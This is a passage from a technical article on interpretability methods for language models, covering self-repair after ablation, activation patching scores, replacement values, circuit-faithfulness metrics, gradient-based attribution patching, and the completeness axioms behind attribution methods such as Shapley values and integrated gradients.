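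Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalization in the examples they checked. This doesn't contradict the earlier figure, because they swapped an activation for its value on the opposite statement rather than deleting it, and a swap doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream vector. They say their check doesn't carry over to deletions.

### Adding up the repairs

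Gupta and colleagues combined all of these processes in one equation for the name task. They zeroed the heads that attend to the correct name and raise its logit, then split the result into

remaining loss = removed contribution − eased suppression − backup − normalization

Eased suppression is the change in the copy-suppression heads' contributions. Backup is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLPs. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Eased suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and backup for 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for normalization.

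They then compared six Pythia models, adjusting the ablation so that each model lost a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits:

| Model | Removed contribution | Eased suppression | Backup | Normalization | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
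| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

The three smaller models end up slightly better at the task than before the ablation, while the three larger ones still show 54% to 68% of the loss. Models in the same family also recover in different ways. The smallest model recovers mainly through eased suppression, and the next two almost entirely through backup. Normalization makes up for 1% to 15% of the removed contribution, well below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, as the formula would lead us to expect for a logit difference of about 4.

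Self-repair is a sum of positive and negative changes, so its net size is a poor measure of how much the rest of the network has changed. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the surviving heads outside the copy-suppression group add only 0.07 logits in total. But when Gupta and colleagues held 34 selected backup heads at their original outputs, the remaining loss rose from 0.58 to 0.88. Other heads may have been changing in the opposite direction, though the researchers haven't tested this.

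These results don't yet establish that self-repair fades away in large models. They come from one task with templated sentences, and 12 billion parameters is small compared with the leading models of 2026. The original studies used older and mostly even smaller models. Results from a second model family, OPT, give some support to the idea that self-repair fades with size. Gupta and colleagues damaged the heads in these models by rounding their weights to 4 bits instead of deleting them. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 41% in the smallest model to 98% in the largest.

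### Which number gives a component's importance?

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a high direct effect and perfect self-repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. Both answers are reasonable, because "important" can refer to what a component contributes in the intact run or to whether deleting it changes the model's answer. In the version of the toy model where M compensates for deleting H1, H1 contributes 5 logits in the intact run, and A would not be ahead without them. But H1 isn't necessary, because A still wins after we delete it.

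The same puzzle comes up outside neural networks. If two people throw rocks at a bottle and the first rock smashes it just before the second arrives, the first throw broke the bottle, even though the second would have broken it anyway. Philosophers call this preemption, and H1 with M as its backup fits that pattern. In the related case of overdetermination, both causes act and either would have been enough, as when both rocks hit the bottle at the same moment. McGrath and colleagues suggest that computer scientist Joseph Halpern's 2016 account of actual causality may help to decide which component is responsible.

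In Halpern's account, an event can be a cause even if the outcome would have happened without it, as long as removing the event would have changed the outcome with certain other things held as they actually were. If we hold M at the 1 logit it contributed in the intact run and remove H1, A trails by 2, so H1 counts as a cause of A's win. The direct effect is calculated the same way. In a case of overdetermination, where two heads are both active and either could have put A ahead alone, neither would pass the test by itself, but the pair would count as a joint cause. An analyst would have to remove both heads to see that they mattered.

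The test is less helpful with erasure. Removing H1 while holding H2 at −3 also puts A behind by 2, but only because H2 is still subtracting a signal that no longer exists. In every normal run of this version, H2 cancels 3 of the 5 logits that H1 writes, so H1 adds only 2 to A's lead. The total effect of 2 therefore describes H1's role better, even in the intact model. If H2 is instead a genuine backup, the direct contribution of 5 describes that role better, and the total effect of 2 measures how much the model depends on H1.

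Someone who wants to remove an ability from a model needs to know which components are necessary for it. Rohweder and colleagues point out that a model could keep a harmful capability unless an alignment method deals with every mechanism that can produce it. Rushing and Nanda think that self-repair is often a smaller problem for mapping a circuit, because the analyst only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and they still stand out when self-repair hides a good part of their effect. Borderline components are the most likely to be misclassified, especially if self-repair is much stronger for some than for others.

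## Do ablation and patching percentages avoid these problems?

Researchers often report ablation and patching results as percentages too, for example that patching a head restores 67% of a model's preference for the right answer. These percentages include the responses of later components, which logit shares leave out. But they still depend on a baseline and a denominator, and unlike signed logit shares, they don't have to add up to 100%.

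### The normalized patching score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe patching as three runs of a model. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the corrupted run uses a similar one such as "The Colosseum is in". The third run repeats the corrupted prompt with one component's output copied from the clean run. The analyst subtracts the logit of "Rome" from the logit of "Paris" in all three runs and calculates

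score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A score of 0% means the patch changed nothing, and 100% means it restored the clean result. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models read bar charts, divides effects by the gap between the two runs to make them more comparable across questions and models.

The corrupted run is the baseline, so the score depends on which corrupted prompt the analyst picks. In the toy model, A leads B by 3 logits on the clean prompt, and H2's contribution is −0.6 times H1's. Suppose that H1, H2 and M all contribute 0 to the lead on one corrupted prompt. On another, suppose that H1 contributes −5, H2 contributes +3, and M contributes 1 as usual, for a lead of −1.

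| Patched component | Lead after patch, first prompt | Score | Lead after patch, second prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head H1 | 2 | 67% | 3 | 100% |
| Head H2 | −3 | −100% | −7 | −150% |
| MLP M | 1 | 33% | −1 | 0% |
| **Sum of scores** | | **0%** | | **−50%** |

M scores 0% on the second prompt because its output there is the same as on the clean prompt, even though it still adds one logit to A.

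The denominator can also be close to zero. If the clean and corrupted leads were 3 and 2.9, a patch that raised the lead by half a logit would score 500%. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) warns of this and instead counts how often the patched model ranks the right text above the wrong one. A small denominator can't inflate that count, but the count misses any change too small to alter a ranking. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) divides the average effect by the average gain from a reference patch, which keeps prompts with nearly equal leads from dominating the result. It also confirms that the average gain stays positive when the prompts are randomly redrawn.

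A patch can have its full effect without scoring 100%. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how models compare numbers, the denominator averages 10 to 13 logits and serves only as a common scale. A successful patch in that study should produce a number that isn't an answer to the clean prompt, so the clean run doesn't represent full success.

### Why the effects don't add up

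Replacing H1's output with zeros lowers A's lead by 2 logits. Doing the same to H2 alone raises the lead by 3, and doing it to M alone lowers it by 1. These changes sum to 0, but removing all three components together eliminates A's whole lead of 3. The separate experiments count H2's contribution of −3 twice, once when H1 is removed, where it reduces the loss from 5 to 2, and again when H2 is removed.

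In a post on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván give a more extreme example. One node performs a task perfectly, while a second always outputs +1 and a third always outputs −1. Removing either the second or the third ruins the result, but removing both changes nothing, so the pair looks irrelevant if the analyst treats it as a single node.

In real models, the joint effect of several components can exceed the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL after corrupting the subject of a factual prompt. Restoring 3, 5 and 10 neighboring layers together gave peak effects of 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects, respectively.

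Effects measured separately can also overlap heavily. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) patched each of the 48 layers of Qwen2.5-14B, one at a time, on math problems containing typos. Recovery ranged from 26.2% in the last layer to 82.1% in layer 23, so the 48 percentages must add up to more than 1,200%. Overlap is normal when clean activations are patched into a corrupted run, because each one already contains the results of earlier clean computation. Shapley values, which the next section covers, restore additivity by averaging each component's effect over different orders of removal.

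### Noising and denoising

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run and tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behavior. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the clean activation was necessary. The natural percentage for noising is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that is lost, (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted).

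In the toy model, both directions give the same percentages because H2 responds in proportion to H1. The percentages can differ completely when components interact. Suppose two heads feed a later component that can give A a 3-logit lead. Both heads are active in the clean run and inactive in the corrupted run.

| How the heads combine | Restored by denoising one head | Lost by noising one head |
|---|---|---|
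| OR: either head is enough | 100% for each | 0% for each |
| AND: both heads are needed | 0% for each | 100% for each |
| ADDER: each head supplies half | 50% for each | 50% for each |

If the heads act as an OR, noising them one at a time misses both, because the other head keeps the lead at 3. Something similar happens when a backup head compensates for an ablated one. If the heads act as an AND, denoising them one at a time misses both, because the other head is still corrupted.

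*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) patches in both directions and reports the average recovery. Averaging the two columns above would give every head 50% regardless of how the heads combine, so the separate figures are more informative.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron detects the combination and raises the logit for "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already reflects everything before it. A denoising score of 100% therefore doesn't mean that the neuron performs the whole computation.

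Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, tried to identify all three kinds of gate in GPT-2 small. They searched for a circuit, the set of connections responsible for a task, once by noising and once by denoising. They labeled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. Then they removed one or two connections leading into the same component. For AND gates, removing one connection changed the model's output about as much as removing two. For OR gates, removing one had little effect, and for ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one.

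In the name task, the AND gates typically combined heads with different functions, while the OR gates almost always combined heads with the same function, as we would expect if the heads were backups for each other. The ADDER gates contributed the most to the output. Most circuit searches use only noising, so they tend to miss some or all of the connections in an OR gate.

The number of gates of each kind is less certain. A greedy search found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while a method that learns which connections to keep found far more ADDERs. The labels also depend on the assumption that the noising and denoising circuits should contain equal numbers of connections. If one circuit is much larger than the other, some ADDER connections get the wrong label.

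### What to put in place of the removed output

An ablation also needs a replacement value, and the result can depend on it more than on the component. On similar prompts, H1 contributes 4 logits to A's lead on average, and on the counterfactual prompt it contributes −5. H2 responds to each replacement:

| Replacement for H1's output | H1's contribution | A's lead | Share of the 3-logit lead lost |
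|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Average over similar prompts | 4 | 2.6 | 13% |
| Output on the counterfactual prompt | −5 | −1 | 133% |

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt. Here, it removes H1's support for A and also adds support for B. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the prompt, and spoofing inserts false information or a combination of signals that did not occur in training.

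Li and Janson propose a replacement that minimizes spoofing. They use gradient descent to find the constant vector that best preserves the model's original predictions across a set of prompts. No replacement chosen without regard to the prompt can do less damage on average, because a random replacement does the average damage of the constants it might draw, and none of those does less damage than the best constant. All these methods delete the same information, so any extra damage from the others must come from spoofing.

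For the median component of GPT-2 small on the name task, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, most of the apparent importance under the older methods came from damage that the replacement values added.

However, optimal ablation assigns no importance to a head that writes the same useful vector on every prompt, because the best constant to replace its output with is that vector. Mean and resample ablation also assign it none, while zero ablation counts its full effect. The right choice therefore again depends on whether the explanation should cover behavior that all the prompts share.

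Replacing a component's output with zeros carries the greatest risk of putting a model into a state it never normally enters. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) had to keep more components to maintain performance with zero ablation than with mean ablation, because, it argues, zeroing an irrelevant component can disturb relevant ones later in the model. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) argues that averages may also be unrealistic, since there may be no actual prompt that produces them. The model can produce an output taken from another prompt, but that output may conflict with the rest of the current run.

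Zhang and Nanda found evidence that another early method, which corrupts a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of key words, disrupts the model. In the name task, the heads that copy the right name normally give it 0.58 of their attention. When names were swapped, these heads attended just as strongly to the other name, but when noise was added, they split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads that direct this attention recovered 104% of the logit difference after a swap but only 49% after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words where possible.

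### How robust are circuit-faithfulness percentages?

Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit for the name task retained 87% of it.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested this circuit with small changes to the method:

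| Change | Effect on the percentage |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Use outputs from other prompts instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every position, ignoring the positions named in the circuit | Lower |
| Calculate the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages from each prompt instead of dividing the two averages | Much higher |

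Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at the positions named in the circuit, the median score was well above 100%, which is worrying because this version of the test best matches the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed. Scores also varied from prompt to prompt, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can match the model on average while failing on many individual prompts.

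The choice of ablation can even change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer whose weights implement a known program, which computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only position numbers, which are the same for every input. Zeroing the connection destroys this information, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy. An earlier evaluation had graded three search algorithms based on resampling against the circuit required under zero ablation, and the algorithms fell short. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the circuit required under resampling, all three scored perfectly.

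An 87% score therefore depends on both the circuit and the test. Miller and colleagues list six choices that define the test, including the replacement value, the positions and the direction of patching. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed made the same six choices, so readers can't directly compare their percentages.

### An audit of head ablation in GPT-2 small

Coding errors can matter even more than the choice of method. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 small didn't ablate single heads. To remove a head, a program has to zero that head's section of the heads' joined outputs before the attention layer multiplies them by its output matrix. This program zeroed a section of the same size after that multiplication, when each number could already contain a mixture of all twelve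 heads.

Huang compared the faulty and corrected versions on a task in which the model reads four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of 0.057. Their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

The audit also showed that accuracy can hide an ablation's effect. GPT-2 small got 0% of a set of addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It got 99.5% of the copying problems right, and an ablation could make it much less confident on those without changing its answers. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which can fall in both cases.

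Probability also has a floor. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments on the name task, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run. No patch could lower it by more than that, so negative head 11.10 stood out in the logit difference but not in the probability. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference can mislead too. If the corrupted run strongly favors the wrong answer, a patch that merely damages the model can lower that answer's logit and look like partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately would expose this.

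Huang then tested whether the five most important heads mattered more than others, selecting them on 100 copying problems and measuring their effects on 100 new ones. Ablating one of the five lowered the right word's log-probability by 0.412 on average, which corresponds to cutting its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random sets of heads and 0.051 for sets from the same layers. None of the 1,000 sets of either kind matched the selected five.

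The evidence that these heads specialize in copying was much weaker. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on addition by 0.139, but random sets of heads matched or beat that difference about 8% of the time. In a larger rerun with 500 examples, the difference fell to 0.056, and random sets matched or beat it about 27% of the time. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where an ablation can disturb almost everything that follows. Huang used only zero ablation, so part of the effect may come from putting the model into an unfamiliar state. The result was clearer in the smaller DistilGPT2, where the selected heads affected copying more than addition.

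### Estimating patching effects with gradients

Patching every component separately is expensive. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the largest Chinchilla model has about 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position, and each would need its own run. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a faster approximation. For a component whose output is *n*, the estimated effect of noising is

estimated effect = (*n*_corrupted − *n*_clean) · (gradient of the metric with respect to *n*, taken in the clean run)

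The gradient gives the effect of a very small change, and the formula assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the size of the change. The method estimates the effects of all components from two ordinary runs and one backward pass to compute gradients. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy applied it to connections and found that it recovered circuits better than existing methods.

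Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two common reasons why the estimate misses important components. The first is saturation. Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions, with 99.75% on one of them. A patch that reverses the preference changes the attention by 99.5 percentage points, but the gradient predicts a change of about 3 points because the attention curve is almost flat where the head starts.

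The second reason is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. If a component directly contributes 5 logits and later components cancel 4.5 of them, its total effect is 0.5 logits. A gradient that overstates the cancellation by 11% gives an estimate of about zero.

Kramár and colleagues correct for saturation by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the model. To correct for cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. They then check the highest-ranked components with ordinary patching, which catches false positives but not components that the estimate ranked too low. To limit that risk, they patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate how large a missed effect could plausibly be. They tested Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, mostly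 on individual neurons and parts of attention heads. The approximation may be worse for whole layers, where a patch makes a larger change.

OR gates cause a related problem. While one head keeps the gate on, a small change in the other has no effect, so the gradient in the clean run is close to zero for both. Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore conclude that gradient-based searches that use only noising can't find any of an OR gate's connections.

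Researchers now often use gradients for a broad search and patching for confirmation. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to find where Qwen3-4B weighs sooner rewards against later ones. Both methods ranked layer 24 highest among the attention layers. They used different prompts, so their agreement is better evidence than a repeated test would be. But the methods aren't fully independent, because the gradient method estimates the effect of the same kind of intervention that patching performs.

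### What interventions add to direct contributions

Because patching includes the responses of later components, it can find parts that DLA ranks too low, such as the early head in Chinchilla's multiple-choice circuit. But like DLA with a counterfactual baseline, a patch reveals only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". This can locate components that distinguish the two people, but not those that make the model answer with a country in both cases. *how to think about activation patching* describes a model as a huge number of circuits, many of them active on any given input. A low score on one pair of prompts therefore doesn't show that a component is inactive.

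A total effect also doesn't show how a component's influence reaches the output. Removing H1 lowers A's logit by 2 in the toy model, but it would do the same if H1 contributed nothing directly and H2 contributed 2 logits in response to H1. Path patching and DLA can both distinguish these cases. DLA attributes 5 logits to H1 in the toy model and none in the alternative.

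## Does an attribution become correct by adding up to the whole?

The direct contributions of H1, H2 and M (5, −3 and 1) add up to A's 3-logit lead over B, while the effects of removing them one at a time add up to 0. Researchers who study attribution, or how to divide a model's output among its inputs or parts, call adding up to the whole "completeness", and many treat it as a basic requirement. It is a weak requirement because very different sets of numbers can meet it, so meeting it doesn't by itself make the contributions the better explanation.

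### One requirement with four names

Most of this literature divides an output among input features, such as the pixels of an image. The same methods apply to components if we treat each component's output as an input to the rest of the model.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define completeness relative to a baseline. If *F* is the model, *x* the input and *x*′ the baseline, the attributions must add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′). Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along the way:

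IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

Suppose a model has one input, and its output equals the input from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the gradient alone would give the input an attribution of zero. Between 0 and 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying that average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

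Completeness holds here because adding up all the small changes along a path gives the total change. The original proof assumed only that *F* has a gradient almost everywhere, which is not enough because the straight line can run along a crease where *F* has no gradient. For example, max(*x*₁, *x*₂) has no gradient anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) credit Lerma and Lucas with finding the error and give conditions that guarantee completeness, such as a gradient that exists everywhere and changes continuously.

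Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's payoff among its members. Members join one at a time, each is credited with the change in payoff on joining, and the credits are averaged over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of members, *S* runs over every group that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the payoff of that group alone. Game theorists call the completeness property "efficiency", and Lundberg and Lee (2017) call it "local accuracy" in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Their framework, SHAP, applies Shapley values to predictions and measures each prediction relative to the model's average output.

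*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which works backward through a network one neuron at a time. Its version of the rule, summation-to-delta, requires the credits for each neuron to add up to the difference between the neuron's activation and its activation on a reference input. Take a neuron that subtracts 10 from its input and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. At an input of 11, it outputs 1. Multiplying the gradient by the input assigns 11 to the input and −10 to the bias, which add up to 1. DeepLIFT with a reference of zero also gives a total of 1, but it assigns 1 to the input and nothing to the bias.

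The oldest of the four methods for neural networks is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). LRP starts with the output score and passes it back toward the input, keeping the total the same at every layer, which they compare to a conservation law. In the simplest version, each neuron divides its credit among its inputs in proportion to their signed contributions. The rule needs an adjustment when these contributions cancel, because their sum is the denominator.

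### When DLA and the other methods agree

DLA assumes a linear last step with the normalization frozen. If we also measure from zero and stop components from responding to each other, five different calculations give the same numbers. Write the lead as

lead = *k* · *c*₁ + *k* · *c*₂ + … + *k* · *c*ₙ

where *c*ᵢ is component *i*'s output and the fixed vector *k* combines the difference between the two unembedding rows with the frozen normalization. Then:

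- DLA gives component *i* the term *k* · *c*ᵢ by definition.
- Gradient times input gives *k* · *c*ᵢ, because the gradient of the lead with respect to *c*ᵢ is *k*.
- Integrated gradients give *k* · *c*ᵢ, because the gradient is *k* at every point on the line, so its average is *k* too.
- Ablating component *i* alone takes away *k* · *c*ᵢ and leaves every other term as it was.
- Adding component *i* to any group of components raises the lead by *k* · *c*ᵢ, so the Shapley value, an average of these equal increases, is also *k* · *c*ᵢ.

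A final bias would add a constant to the lead without changing any of the five. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves a similar result for linear models. It covers gradient times input, DeepLIFT with a zero baseline, a common version of LRP, and removing one feature at a time.

If the baseline changes, each method that uses one subtracts the new baseline's contribution. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model, the SHAP value of an independent feature is its weight times the difference you get from its value minus its average. For H1, this is the same 1-logit deviation that DLA gave with an average baseline.

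DLA and integrated gradients always agree on the frozen last step because that step is linear, so their agreement doesn't show whether the contributions describe the whole network well.

### Three ways to divide three logits

The results differ when H2's output can change with H1's. Suppose we run the toy model with every possible group of components present and the rest set to zero. H2 still contributes −0.6 times what H1 contributes. We can leave out the embedding because it adds nothing to the lead in any run.

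| Components present | A's lead |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| H1 | 5 |
| H2 | 0 |
| M | 1 |
| H1 and H2 | 2 |
| H1 and M | 6 |
| H2 and M | 1 |
| H1, H2 and M | 3 |

The three components can be added in six orders. In the three where H1 comes before H2, H1 adds 5 logits and H2 then subtracts 3. In the other three, H2 adds nothing because it has nothing to read, and H1 then adds 2. The Shapley values are therefore (5 + 2) / 2 = 3.5 for H1, (−3 + 0) / 2 = −1.5 for H2, and 1 for M.

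An analyst could also argue that H2's −3 logits come entirely from H1's output, and assign them to H1. H1 then gets 5 − 3 = 2 logits and H2 gets 0.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, we need to scale the components smoothly. Let *a*, *b* and *m* be dials that multiply the outputs of H1, H2 and M, with 0 for off and 1 for normal:

lead = 5*a* − 3*ab* + *m*

| Method | H1 | H2 | M | Sum |
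|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLA | 5 | −3 | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley values | 3.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Passing H2's credit back | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Removing one component at a time | 2 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | −3 | 1 | 0 |

The methods differ only in how they treat the term −3*ab*, which depends on both heads. DLA assigns it to H2, passing the credit back assigns it to H1, and Shapley values split it equally. Removing one component at a time counts it twice. All the complete methods give the two heads a combined contribution of 2 logits, so merging the heads into one component would remove the difference.

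DLA is a Shapley calculation that uses only one order, the order in which the model computes its components. If we add components in that order, in any model with a frozen final normalization, each one receives the same inputs as in the original run and adds exactly its direct contribution to the logit.

More axioms don't settle which answer is right. Sundararajan and colleagues list three others alongside completeness:

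- An input that never affects the output gets no credit.
- Attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions.
- Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions (implementation invariance).

A theorem from economics, where the same mathematics divides the cost of a shared project, shows that only path methods satisfy all four. These methods follow a path from the baseline to the input, or average over several paths. All three complete answers in the toy model come from paths, so the theorem does not rule any of them out. Turning up H1's dial first gives 5 and −3, turning up H2's first gives 2 and 0, and turning up both together gives 3.5 and −1.5.

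Sundararajan and colleagues choose among paths by requiring symmetry, so that two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal credit. The straight line is the only single path that guarantees this, though averages over several paths, including Shapley values, can also satisfy it. The straight line is also useful inside a network, where the axes used to describe a vector are often arbitrary, because it gives all the credit to the direction in which the vector points, whichever axes are used.

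Symmetry also matters for the best-known argument for Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee state that only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, zero credit for missing features, and consistency, which means that a feature's credit never falls if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every group. They build on Peyton Young's 1985 theorem, which also assumes symmetry. The toy model shows that this assumption is necessary, although Lundberg and Lee treat it as redundant. Always adding H1, then H2, then M satisfies the three listed properties and gives credits of 5, −3 and 1. A fixed order lacks symmetry because, if either of two heads could do a job alone, the one added first would get all the credit.

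Symmetry is less clearly the right criterion for components than for pixels. H2 takes H1's output as input, but H1 can't take H2's, so there is a natural order in which to add them.

Even the two symmetric methods, integrated gradients and Shapley values, can disagree. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the smaller input, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Shrikumar and colleagues prefer to credit both inputs. They introduced a second DeepLIFT rule partly because the basic rule, which also credits only the smaller input, hides the fact that both matter.

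Such disagreements are common. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that asking which explanation is correct is usually the wrong question, because each method's explanation depends on its own choice of baseline, path and so on. For components inside a network, we can often do better by specifying the intervention we care about, since the table of groups shows exactly what happens in each case.

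### How little completeness rules out

Any set of attributions with a nonzero sum becomes complete if we multiply it by the right number. Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues point out in *Soft Local Completeness* that this works even for a map that gives every pixel of an image the same importance. In the toy model, giving H1, H2 and M one logit each is complete but explains nothing.

Bach and colleagues had already warned that more than one attribution can satisfy their conservation law, and that satisfying it does not make an attribution meaningful. Their counterexample divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term, which is the absolute-share rule that made H2 appear to support A.

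Completeness also doesn't stop credit from depending on irrelevant details of a calculation. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show this with the product of 2, 3 and 4. They use the multiplication rule from AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, which splits credit equally between two factors. A network that multiplies 2 by 3 first divides the credit differently from one that multiplies 3 by 4 first:

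| Method | Credit for 2 | Credit for 3 | Credit for 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, computing (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| LRP, computing 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Leave-one-out removes a single input and measures the change, so it is ablation applied to inputs. Setting any factor to zero destroys the whole product, which is why each gets 24. (The row for integrated gradients and Shapley values uses a baseline of zero.)

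The same problem appeared when You et al. trained small attention models without softmax on images of digits. Two ways of ordering the same matrix multiplications gave attributions that were not fully correlated. They also compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP in BERT, an older language model. CP-LRP treats attention weights as constants and passes credit only through the information the heads copy. It matched leave-one-out better on two sets of movie reviews, although AttnLRP does better on tests that insert or delete words in order of credit. Both methods aim to conserve the total, so we can't use conservation to choose between them.

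Leave-one-out is a questionable standard, though. A complete method's attributions must sum to the output of 24, so no such method could match the leave-one-out values of 24, 24 and 24. Leave-one-out also assigns zero to both of two inputs when either alone would produce the same output. The result about the order of multiplication is stronger because it doesn't rely on leave-one-out.

Implementation invariance matters less for DLA, which isn't meant to satisfy it. The property suits a doctor who wants to know which pixels influenced a diagnosis and has no reason to care how the network groups its multiplications. But which head produced a token's logits depends on how the network is built, so a researcher asking that question should get different answers for two networks that do the same job with different heads.

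### Impossibility results

A complete attribution can't always match the effects of removing components. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* defines a family of tests called sensitivity-*n*. An attribution passes if the total credit of every group of *n* features equals the change in output when we remove that group. In the toy model, *n* = 1 requires credits of 2, −3 and 1, which sum to 0, but *n* = 3 requires a sum of 3, so no attribution passes both tests. For a linear model, one attribution can pass every test, because the features don't interact.

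Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general result about small changes. If an attribution method is complete and linear, someone who has only a feature's attribution can't be sure of doing better than random guessing when predicting whether a slight increase in that feature would raise or lower the output. Linear here means that whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

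The theorem has two conditions. First, the baseline must include values outside the neighborhood in question, as a black image or a set of training examples normally would. Second, the class of possible models must contain functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Reasonably large neural networks meet this second condition, but linear models don't.

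The proof relies on the distance between the input and the baseline. For a function of a single feature, completeness fixes the attribution at *f*(*x*) minus the average of *f* over the baseline. We can choose any behavior near *x*, then bend the function far from *x* to get any attribution we like. A function that increases near *x* can therefore get the same attribution as one that decreases there, so no test based on the attribution can distinguish them.

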